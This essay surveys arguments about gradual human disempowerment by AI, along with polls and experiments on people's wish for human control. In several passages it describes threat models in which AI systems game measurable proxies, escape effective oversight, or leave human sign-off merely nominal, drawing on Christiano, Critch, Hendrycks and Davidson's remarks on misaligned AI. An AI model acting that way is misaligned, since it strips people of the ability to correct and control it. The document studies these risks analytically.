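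The record of oil states only partly supports this comparison. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, when the same rulers were already in power. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also compares AI with oil wealth, is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

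Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to share the money. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can later withdraw what he gave under threat, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt much less threatening.

Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. They attribute Norway's success to the democracy and competent civil service it had before it found oil, and they cite research finding that oil discoveries made most states less democratic, but not those that were already strongly democratic. Today's established democracies would have similar institutions in place when AI revenue arrived. However, Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army, so its success doesn't show what would happen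 if it could replace them.

Rich countries are still far from this position. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing the use of AI early, before governments lose the incentive to look after displaced workers. The tax could pay for that support, but it would also further reduce the state's reliance on citizens' wages, which is the condition Drago and Laine fear.

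### How pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. Firms that profit from AI can lobby against limits on it, and governments that fear falling behind other countries may agree. People who work with AI all day may come to see human judgement as outdated and slow, and vote accordingly. People who lose their wages turn to the state for an income while the state is losing its reasons to provide one.

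The same links could also help people. Voters who still have money and rights can make governments regulate firms, and that regulation can help people keep their money and rights. The outcome depends on whether institutions' dependence on people falls faster than people respond, which nobody has measured.

Several earlier writers described parts of this process. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano worried that AI would make institutions very good at pursuing whatever they can measure. Police might reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would gradually lose the ability to correct this, because their reasoning could no longer compete with the AI systems producing these results.

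Andrew Critch, a mathematician, told a story in 2021 about companies that automate their management one after another and increasingly trade among themselves. By the time people see that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Critch's main point was that replacing any one company would change little, because another would take over its role. Hendrycks described the process in evolutionary terms in 2023, arguing that competition between firms and armies selects for AI systems that act with little oversight. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions have served people largely because the institutions needed them, which explains why ordinary safeguards such as markets and elections might weaken just when people need those safeguards.

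### Slow adoption and costly mistakes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. AI, too, has to go through product development, reorganisation and regulation before it changes the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

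They argue that companies have selfish reasons to keep control, because systems they can't control make expensive mistakes. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permit to run driverless taxis in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the taxi business. Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept growing. If this is typical, companies that delegate carelessly lose out to more careful competitors.

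*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts the argument about slow adoption but points out that this argument describes institutions and gives little indication of where they will be in fifty years. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on fast adoption, and slow adoption matters to it mainly because it gives people time to react. Rapidly improving models don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish what AI can do from what organisations do with it.

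Expensive mistakes make a firm careful only if the firm bears the cost. Cruise bore the cost because state regulators withdrew its permit. An insurer that wrongly refuses an operation may pay nothing, and competition then gives it no reason to be careful. The number of jobs in AI control can also grow while people control very little, since the two examiners who sign 500 decisions a day hold such jobs.

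In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs are slow, citing average growth in output and unemployment below 5%. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend countering misuse of AI through ordinary policymaking that makes society more resilient, instead of emergency powers over AI companies. But they concede that the US government is bad at ordinary policymaking, where someone can block a decision at too many points. Their essay is about misuse, but the concession also bears on gradual disempowerment, because time to react helps little if the government can't use it.

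Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cautions against extrapolating from the technology alone. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had not happened on the scale they feared, and most observers were surprised by the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users.

### Owners, voters and kings

Another objection is that even if most human work disappears, people would not lose power as a result. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. AI may produce most books and films, but people would still choose and pay for them. Heads of government and company directors would keep their formal powers and could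 ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose those powers. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Davidson concludes that the scenario is convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue what the people it serves want, or if power ends up with a small group of people. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone without either condition is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. With well-aligned AI, handing over decisions could be wise, because people are often selfish or incompetent and the AI might serve their interests better than they do.

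Ownership protects people less if it can become a formality, like an examiner's signature. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the name of a king whose authority is almost entirely formal, since he decides neither the rates nor the spending. Similarly, a shareholder could collect dividends from a company whose AI makes every decision and have no idea how to judge what the company does. Owners also need a state to enforce their property rights. A worker who is robbed of her savings can earn more, but someone who lives only on investments cannot, so people without wages depend more on a state that may need them less.

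The example of the king also supports Davidson's argument. English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after his opponents invited a foreign prince to invade. If people lost power to AI in that way, they would see it happening and could resist. It would also look more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish from their scenario.

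The disagreement over alignment is partly about whose wishes the AI follows. A ministry's AI could faithfully serve the ministry's procedures and budget while the minister approves what it proposes. Davidson's argument implies that the minister would notice and change the AI's instructions. That is plausible for a decision she cares about and understands, but less plausible for the thousands she never sees.

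*How to Count AIs*, a legal paper from March 2026, proposes putting AI agents inside companies that people own, in order to keep ownership meaningful. It responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. Owners do not want an AI to spend company assets on its own aims, so they have a motive to supervise it, but they would still need the time and information to do so.

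Even if Davidson is right, the majority who prefer human control in surveys may gain little. Most people own little capital and lead neither a country nor an AI company. Davidson accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value, and that power could then pass to business executives, officials and large owners. If someone wants a person to decide her insurance claim and doesn't get one, it may not matter much to her whether the system serves a few hundred people or nobody.

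### Resistance and better-equipped citizens

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Jedlička finds only self-reinforcing feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account, where each loss of influence leads to another and nobody's alarm slows the process. Jedlička expects protest movements and countermovements, countries that take different paths, and people who resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom. Expecting very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before such AI exists, and the outcome might be a reversal instead of a steady decline.

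This is a serious gap in a theory about decades of social change. Jedlička's historical analogies show that resistance can redirect a technology, though Jedlička offers them only to illustrate patterns. Whether resistance succeeds here may depend on when it comes. In the insurance example, a strike works in the first year but fails a few years later, so a movement that waits until delegation is visible would start too late. Jedlička predicts that alarm will run ahead of the technology, in which case it would come while people still had leverage.

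AI could also make citizens stronger. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. Rose Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, told Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems so that they can check one another. A court with its own AI could examine how a ministry's system reaches its decisions. This check could work even if no one's labour were valuable, provided the ministry was willing to open its records and obey the ruling.

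For individuals the benefit is less certain, because AI may change what they say on their own behalf. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If such teams work faster, but their output reflects the AI's values more than those of the people in them, they could win the market. A growing share of work would then drift away from human values, even though people still held every job.

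### Signs to look for

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that could show whether the process is under way. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, how well AI can change people's beliefs, and how many people form close relationships with it. For the state, they would track AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security forces, whether people can still understand the laws, and whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

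Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, and a high figure would be consistent with Davidson's benign handover as well as with disempowerment. They would also miss nominal oversight if a company recorded a decision as human-made because someone had signed it. Whether votes still change policy bears more directly on disempowerment, but it is harder to measure.

Researchers could test the role of dependence more directly by comparing institutions whose members object equally strongly but have different amounts of leverage. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an insurer that would shut down if its staff walked out should delegate later than one that could carry on without them. If both delegate at the same pace, dependence wasn't holding them back. For states, the test would be a country whose revenue shifts from wages to AI companies. If it kept funding schools and pensions for decades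 and its voters could still change its policies, it would resemble Norway, except that it would no longer need its citizens' work.

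## What surveys find about the wish for human control

In the imagined case of the insurer without rivals, polls kept finding that 90% of members wanted people to decide. Real surveys find that majorities almost as large want people to make decisions that can change or end someone's life, such as whether to grant parole or fire on a target. These majorities are smaller when the questions are worded in certain ways.

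### Decisions about people

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Researchers asked about five decisions: whom to hire, lend money to, admit to college, release on parole, or treat first. For each decision, fewer than 10% of respondents would let AI have the final say unsupervised. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved. Others would accept AI as an assistant, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

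An insurer that kept all twenty examiners and gave them an AI recommendation on every file would satisfy people who accept AI as an assistant. The half or so who want no AI would still object, even though a person with plenty of time made each decision.

In the Rutgers survey, 72% of Americans had nevertheless tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Using AI is compatible with wanting human control, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter still decides whether to send it. Some people may also use AI without wanting to. Among employed adults, 31% said their job required it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that in a Johns Hopkins University survey, almost half of working adults under 30 had felt pressure to use AI tools, compared with about a fifth of those aged 60 and over.

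The Johns Hopkins researchers also asked about a legal right to deal with a person. From 29 April to 4 May 2026, the polling company SurveyUSA surveyed 2,122 adults for them, all recruited online by the company. More than 73% wanted such a right in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026). This is a more modest demand than keeping AI out of the decision. An insurer whose AI sent out every letter could meet it by having someone answer the phone, but the patient would gain control only if that person could change the decision.

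People are just as reluctant to take orders from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. It asked whether they would be willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning tasks and setting schedules. Eighty per cent said they would be unwilling and 15% said they would be willing. Among white-collar workers, 88% were unwilling, compared with 81% of blue-collar workers.

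The stakes of a task seem to matter more than whether an institution or the user delegates it. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,500 adults. Respondents were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching the web, but less comfortable with it making diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their money or driving their taxi. Answers differed only slightly between old and young.

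Personal contact matters too. For Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults in late May which professions AI should replace. 53% chose none of the listed professions. The most common choice was customer service staff (17%), followed by financial advisers (14%) and members of Congress (12%). Only 8% would replace primary care doctors, and 5% hairdressers.

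### If AI were more accurate

Some people may want a human involved only because they think humans decide better. Pollsters can find out how many by asking respondents to assume that the AI is more accurate. When Quinnipiac did this for medical scans, 81% said they would prefer to rely on both AI and a human reader, even if the AI were proven more accurate, while 14% would prefer a human alone and 3% AI alone.

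The 81% are hard to interpret because the question didn't specify whether the pair would do better than the AI alone. A respondent who thinks two readers catch more than one could choose the combination purely for accuracy. The 14% are easier to interpret, because if they accepted the premise, they would knowingly choose the less accurate reader.

In one of its international Global Dialogues surveys, the Collective Intelligence Project avoided this problem by asking 1,103 people in 69 countries to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never choose the rules everyone has to follow. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected, a reason unrelated to accuracy. Taken literally, this reason would also rule out human judges,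 who don't serve the sentences they hand down. Respondents may have meant that they want to answer to someone who lives under the same laws and could be tried for breaking them.

Other surveys suggest that doubts about AI's accuracy explain much of the reluctance. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Over those three years, the share who think so fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people now consider AI about as good as a person. The share hardly changed for hiring recommendations. Some people who oppose giving AI the final say on hiring may therefore just think it is bad at hiring. The AI company Anthropic (2026) likewise found, in a survey of 51,993 Americans, that people were more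 willing to have AI involved in the kinds of work they thought it did well.

These are comparisons between tasks, however. A survey that followed the same people for several years could show whether those who came to believe AI was as good as a person also became more willing to let it decide. For some decisions, there may be no agreed standard for judging whether AI has become more accurate. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 US citizens in July whether they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 73% said no and 11% said yes.

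### Lethal force and the wording of questions

Morning Consult ran two polls on AI weapons while the US Department of War and Anthropic were in dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned the first, which surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, sponsored the second, which surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March (ARI, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Together with a question from Quinnipiac, the polls show how much the size of the majority depends on wording.

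| Question, in brief | For human control | Against | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF: should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% | not published | not published |
| ARI: should decisions about lethal force involve meaningful human judgement? | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| ARI: should an operator have to approve before an AI-powered system can kill? | 72% | 13% | 15% |
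| ARI: should AI weapons ever decide alone to take a life? | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: should the military use AI to select targets? | 51% | 36% | 13% |

The same people responded to both statements in the ARI poll. Only 11% disagreed that human judgement should play a part, but 29% agreed that AI weapons may sometimes decide alone. So at least 18% agreed with the second statement without disagreeing with the first.

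Some of these respondents may have been consistent. The question was whether AI weapons should "ever" decide alone, and someone could accept that for just one extreme case. A commander who chooses where and when to switch on a weapon has also exercised judgement, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

But the question is also badly designed. It begins "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or no, while the answers run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It ends with a phrase about a human making the final decision, so a hurried reader who approves of that could tick "agree" by mistake. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which is called acquiescence. If one respondent in ten did this, removing them would lower support for human judgement from 75% to 72%, but acceptance of weapons that decide alone from 29% to 21%. Acquiescence therefore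 inflates support for a minority view much more than for a majority one. The 13% who opposed an approval requirement are probably closer than the 29% to the true share of people who reject human control of lethal force.

The ITIF poll could mislead readers in a different way, because accurate reports of its results can give very different impressions. When respondents chose between policies, 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% opposed even research. In a separate question, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it never deploys them. The statement included reasons for agreeing and none for disagreeing, but the 71% may not reflect any additional support, since the 21% and the 49% already add up to 70%. A newspaper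 could accurately report that seven in ten Americans want to develop AI weapons, or that only one in five wants to use them.

Quinnipiac found the narrowest majority, perhaps because its question didn't specify whether a person would approve the targets. Republicans in that poll supported AI target selection by 56% to 27%, but in the ITIF poll 81% of Republicans, the same share as among Democrats, wanted a human to make the final decision. Many Republicans evidently want software to propose targets and a person to approve them. None of these questions specified how much time that person would have. An officer who approved a target every few seconds would literally meet the demand of the 79% in the ITIF poll, just as two examiners satisfy the insurer's rule about signatures.

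Comparing two polls from different weeks can only suggest how wording affects answers. Survey experiments on autonomous weapons test this more reliably because researchers randomly assign different versions of a question.

### What workers want for their own tasks

Workers can judge delegation from direct knowledge of the decisions involved. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, conducted between January and May 2025, about 844 tasks done on a computer. Workers rated how much they would want an AI to take over a task if it could do all of it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

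Workers' average rating of how much they wanted to hand a task to AI was above 3, labelled "moderately", on 46.1% of tasks. Strong opposition was rare, with an average of 2 or less on only 6.2% of tasks. Among workers who gave a task at least a 3, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose loss might put them out of a job. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average above 3, and one worker wanted help with repetitive work but "no content creation".

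Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human involvement each task needs, on a five-level Human Agency Scale. At the lowest level the AI handles the task alone, and at the highest it can't function without continuous human involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose the highest level. Then 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter.

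The paper treats these ratings as the level of agency workers want, but its question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A travel agent who answers "considerable" may only be predicting that AI will get bookings wrong. If so, the gap between workers and experts is partly a disagreement about what AI can do. Either side could be mistaken, since workers know more about the awkward cases and experts know more about the latest models. The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other, scoring about 0.5 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They were rating the AI of early 2025, which could handle far less than today's.

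Shao and colleagues compared workers' preferences with what developers are building by matching the tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in young technology companies. The start-ups were no more concentrated on tasks that workers wanted to hand over than on other tasks, and 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. The figure is approximate because a language model did the matching from company descriptions. Still, if investors had expected workers' wishes to decide what sells, they would presumably have chosen different start-ups.

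Anthropic's survey, which YouGov ran in November and December 2025, found much more resistance. It asked about 14 kinds of workplace task, and for most of them a majority of respondents wanted no AI involved in their own job. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI even for the tasks at which they rated it highest. The finding is more credible because it runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses.

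These results probably differ from Shao and colleagues' because of who answered and what they had to imagine. Shao and colleagues recruited people from LinkedIn and two websites for online work, asked only about computer tasks they knew, and had them imagine an AI that could do the whole task. Anthropic's sample represented everyone aged 16 or over, so it could include a plumber who never analyses data and might well answer that she wants no AI for data analysis.

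A smaller survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), looked more closely at how people want to divide work with AI. Its 289 participants, all US adults who had used AI, each judged nine of 45 scenarios from everyday life and work. In their own words, many said they would let an AI agent do most of the work as long as they stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final authority. People who thought a task would become less fulfilling wanted less automation. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), 54 knowledge workers who took part in workshops in seven industries similarly expected AI to do menial work under human review, and they worried about losing their skills.

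*From Tool to Agent* also points out that such studies are limited because they ask what workers want AI to do, when many workers already have to work within an arrangement their employer chose. An examiner with 500 files on her desk may favour an equal partnership with AI but be unable to work that way.

The surveys show even less about the people who decide what to automate. Managers took part in Shao and colleagues' study, but they rated only their own tasks. A finance manager who wants to keep approving loans herself might be happy to automate every decision her staff make. To test the assumption that managers take into account only part of what their staff want, researchers would have to ask managers and staff at the same firms about the same decisions.

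### When people trust AI more than officials

In some samples, people trust AI more than the humans who now decide. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 58% of whom trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI in trust, but civil servants ranked below it. In the Washington AI Network's poll of Americans, by contrast, 45% trusted Congress more than AI, 24% trusted AI more, and the rest were unsure.

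Part of the difference may be geographic. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI much more than people in advanced economies, and that differences in age and education don't explain the gap. People in emerging economies also say they have benefited more from AI, and they have more confidence in its safeguards. The wish for human control, which is nearly unanimous in American polls, could therefore be weaker in much of the world.

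People can trust AI more than politicians without wanting it to govern. In CIP's survey of 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when CIP asked how people would most like their community's decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. At least roughly nine in ten of those who thought AI could make better decisions therefore did not choose that option.

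Few respondents wanted another person to decide for them either (8.4%), while 49.7% wanted to make the decisions themselves with an AI to explain the issues. For help with everyday administrative decisions, 45.4% would choose AI and 27.2% a human. "Human control" in these answers mostly means the respondent's own control, so the survey doesn't support leaving officials in charge.

CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the organisation's year, reports that 28% went much further and thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. It also reports that 58% think AI could make better decisions than their local representatives. CIP's index gives 37% for what appears to be the same question, close to the 36.6% in the later survey, so the 58% figure may be a mix-up with the question about trust.

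CIP recruited the participants in its 69-country survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and CIP warns that the results do not represent any country's population. The results show that some people have confidence in AI but refuse to be ruled by it. They do not show how common this is worldwide.

### How firmly people hold these views

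Many respondents had given these subjects little thought. In a poll for ITIF, 79% said a human should make the final decision on lethal force, but 56% had heard "not much" or nothing at all about the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, and only 12% had heard a lot. Political scientists call an issue salient if people pay attention to it, and politicians risk less by opposing the majority on an issue that isn't salient.

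AI in general is better known, though people may overestimate how well they understand it. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and averaged 48%, no better than guessing. Daily AI users were much more confident in their knowledge but scored 49%.

General concern about AI has nevertheless been steady for three years. In June, for its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 52%, the same as in the summer of 2023, and it stayed between 50% and 52% in the intervening years. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, it was only 38%.

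A survey's totals can stay the same while people change their minds in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on two interviews with each of 1,241 Americans, about four months apart. Researchers measured how well the first answers predicted the second. The correlation would be 1 if everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers did not help predict the second. It was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, and only slightly higher, at 0.66, for how often people used AI, a simple question about habits. Views on building data centres nearby were less stable, at 0.55, and opposition to them rose from 49% to 61% between the two interviews.

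Annenberg didn't ask about human control, so its results are only indirect evidence on it. They suggest that most people do lean one way or the other on AI, and that their leaning can shift within months when something draws their attention. Political parties could cause such a shift. In Rutgers' latest survey, 46% of Americans were confident that AI will act in the public interest, almost the same share as in late 2024. But over that period confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Human control of lethal force hasn't yet divided the parties in this way.

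Hearing opposing arguments doesn't seem to weaken the concern much. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, shows people arguments for and against a policy before asking their view. Even then, 79% wanted the government to test decision-making AI programs before anyone uses them, compared with 81% in 2024.

Many of these surveys also share a weakness in how they find respondents. Rutgers, Johns Hopkins and CIP relied on people who sign up for surveys online. Researchers can adjust such a sample to match the population in age, sex or education, but not in how much people like technology if they didn't measure it. Quinnipiac, by contrast, dials random telephone numbers, and Annenberg selects its panel at random, so both can calculate a margin of error.

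Missing the people who never join online panels hardly affects the most lopsided results. If a fifth of American adults never joined them, and all of that fifth would let AI have the final say on parole, total support would still be only 27%, assuming 9% support among everyone else. Telephone and online results are also similar where the questions overlap. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll, 27% said they had never used AI tools, and in Rutgers' online survey, 28% had used none of the major ones.

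### Answers without a price

A poll respondent gives up nothing by choosing a person over an AI, so we can't tell from her answer whether the two insurers' members would regret delegation. It would be more useful to ask whether she would pay an extra $20 a month for a health plan with human examiners, or wait two weeks for an answer that an AI could give in a minute.

The limited evidence suggests that money affects how much automation people want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who expected automation to save them money wanted more of it. The consultancy EY (2026), which has a commercial interest in AI, surveyed more than 18,000 people in several countries. Sixteen per cent had already used AI that acted for them without human intervention, and more than half named faster service and lower costs as its main advantages.

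The Washington AI Network's poll shows how much offering benefits can change opinion on a related subject. Respondents opposed an AI data centre in their area by 47% to 34%, but supported it by 50% to 24% when the pollster added a package that included lower electricity bills, school funding and 500 local jobs. People might be less willing to give up human control over a parole hearing in exchange for benefits than to accept a local data centre, but polls that offer nothing in exchange cannot show whether this is so.

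Over the previous week, 28% of respondents to the same poll had asked a chatbot about a medical symptom or medication, and about a quarter had acted on an AI answer without checking it elsewhere. The latter share was 58% among those who used AI several times a day. Acting on an unchecked answer is delegation by Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's test if the matter was important. Yet only 16% of the whole sample trusted AI "a lot" to be accurate. Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia are among the sponsors of the gala where the Washington AI Network presented the results, which gives the network some reason to stress how much people rely on AI, but the low figure for trust does not favor the sponsors.

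These people were delegating their own decisions and could stop the next day. A man who lets an AI agent look for discounts may still be one of the nine in ten who would not let it make the final decision on parole. He also keeps the discount, whereas an insurer that lets AI decide whether to cover his operation may keep the savings while he bears the risk of a wrongful refusal.

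## Experiments on giving up or keeping a decision

Participants in an experiment, unlike poll respondents, may have to pay part of their winnings to keep a decision, so researchers can measure how much they value keeping it. Researchers have also studied what happens to a group when its members delegate their decisions to software, and asked the members whether they would do it again.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

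Someone who refuses to delegate may value making the decision herself, or she may think she will do better than the delegate. To measure a control premium, an experimenter has to separate these motives. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, did this with a quiz. Participants briefly saw questions from their own quiz and from an anonymous partner's different quiz, and estimated the chance that the person assigned each question would answer it correctly. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly.

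Say a participant gave herself a 55% chance and her partner a 60% chance. By her own estimates, the bet on herself is worth $11 on average and the bet on her partner $12. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up $1 so that her earnings depend on her own answer. If she would switch to her partner once her own chance fell to 50%, her premium is somewhere between $1 and $2.

If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, given their own estimates. They did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

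The premium for control varied widely between people. In their 2012 working paper of the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler estimated the average at $0.62 to $1.19 per choice, depending on how they treated people who never turned down the better bet. By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule had no premium. Eighteen paid an average of $3.02 for control, and six paid to avoid it. When the two bets' chances of success differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone took the better bet.

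These figures may be too low. Participants saw their own estimates on the screen as they chose, so they could hardly miss that they were giving up money. In a version without the estimates, participants bet on themselves more often.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied people in the role of a boss, who could choose a project and the effort to put into it or let a subordinate choose both. More effort made success more likely. The boss stated the lowest effort from the subordinate at which she would delegate, and at that level she should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes.

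Later, the experimenters offered the participant the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked what sure payment she would accept in place of each. If she cared only about money, she would name the same amount for both, because she had earlier treated them as equally good. If she wanted $12 for the gamble she had controlled and $14 for the one the subordinate had controlled, she must have valued the right to decide at $2. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake, and the gap averaged about a sixth of the value of the gamble they had controlled.

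### The premium and a firm's savings

In the two-insurer game, the prisoner's dilemma ended only if members valued human control at $4 million a year or more, 40% of an insurer's profit. A premium of 8% to 17% of profit would be $0.8 million to $1.7 million, so both insurers would still delegate. But the game's figures are invented, and a share of quiz winnings may not translate into the same share of profit.

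Wages are easier to compare. An examiner who would take a 15% pay cut to keep deciding can compete on cost only with an AI that costs at least 85% of her current salary. Twenty examiners earning $80,000 each would together give up $240,000 a year. An insurer that cut the team to two would save $1.44 million a year, before paying for the software.

This leaves out the patients. Both experiments measured what people would give up to decide for themselves instead of letting another person decide. Neither experiment included a machine, and a patient who wants a human examiner isn't asking to make the decision herself. She might value having a human examiner less than the examiner values discretion, but there are many more patients than examiners. If 200,000 policyholders would each pay $10 a year for human review, the total of $2 million would exceed the insurer's savings on wages.

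### When people refuse or accept algorithms

Psychologists began studying people's reluctance to rely on software well before today's AI. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do based on their applications. Participants could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

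In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that about a third of participants used the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. The size of the permitted change mattered little. *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on what it calls a preference for authorship, links this result to the willingness to pay for control, since in both cases people want to help determine the outcome.

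An institution could use this to win acceptance while giving up little control. For example, the insurer could let examiners change any payment the AI recommends by up to 5%, but not refuse it. If they react like the forecasters, many who would have resisted the system will accept it, even though it still decides who gets an operation. Their oversight would be nominal, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't show that.

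Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The effect was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

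The two findings are compatible because Logg and her colleagues' participants kept the final decision, while those in the 2015 experiments had to give it up. Trust also depends on the task. According to research reviewed in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and they resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. A patient could therefore trust an AI to calculate her share of a bill but not to judge whether she needs the operation.

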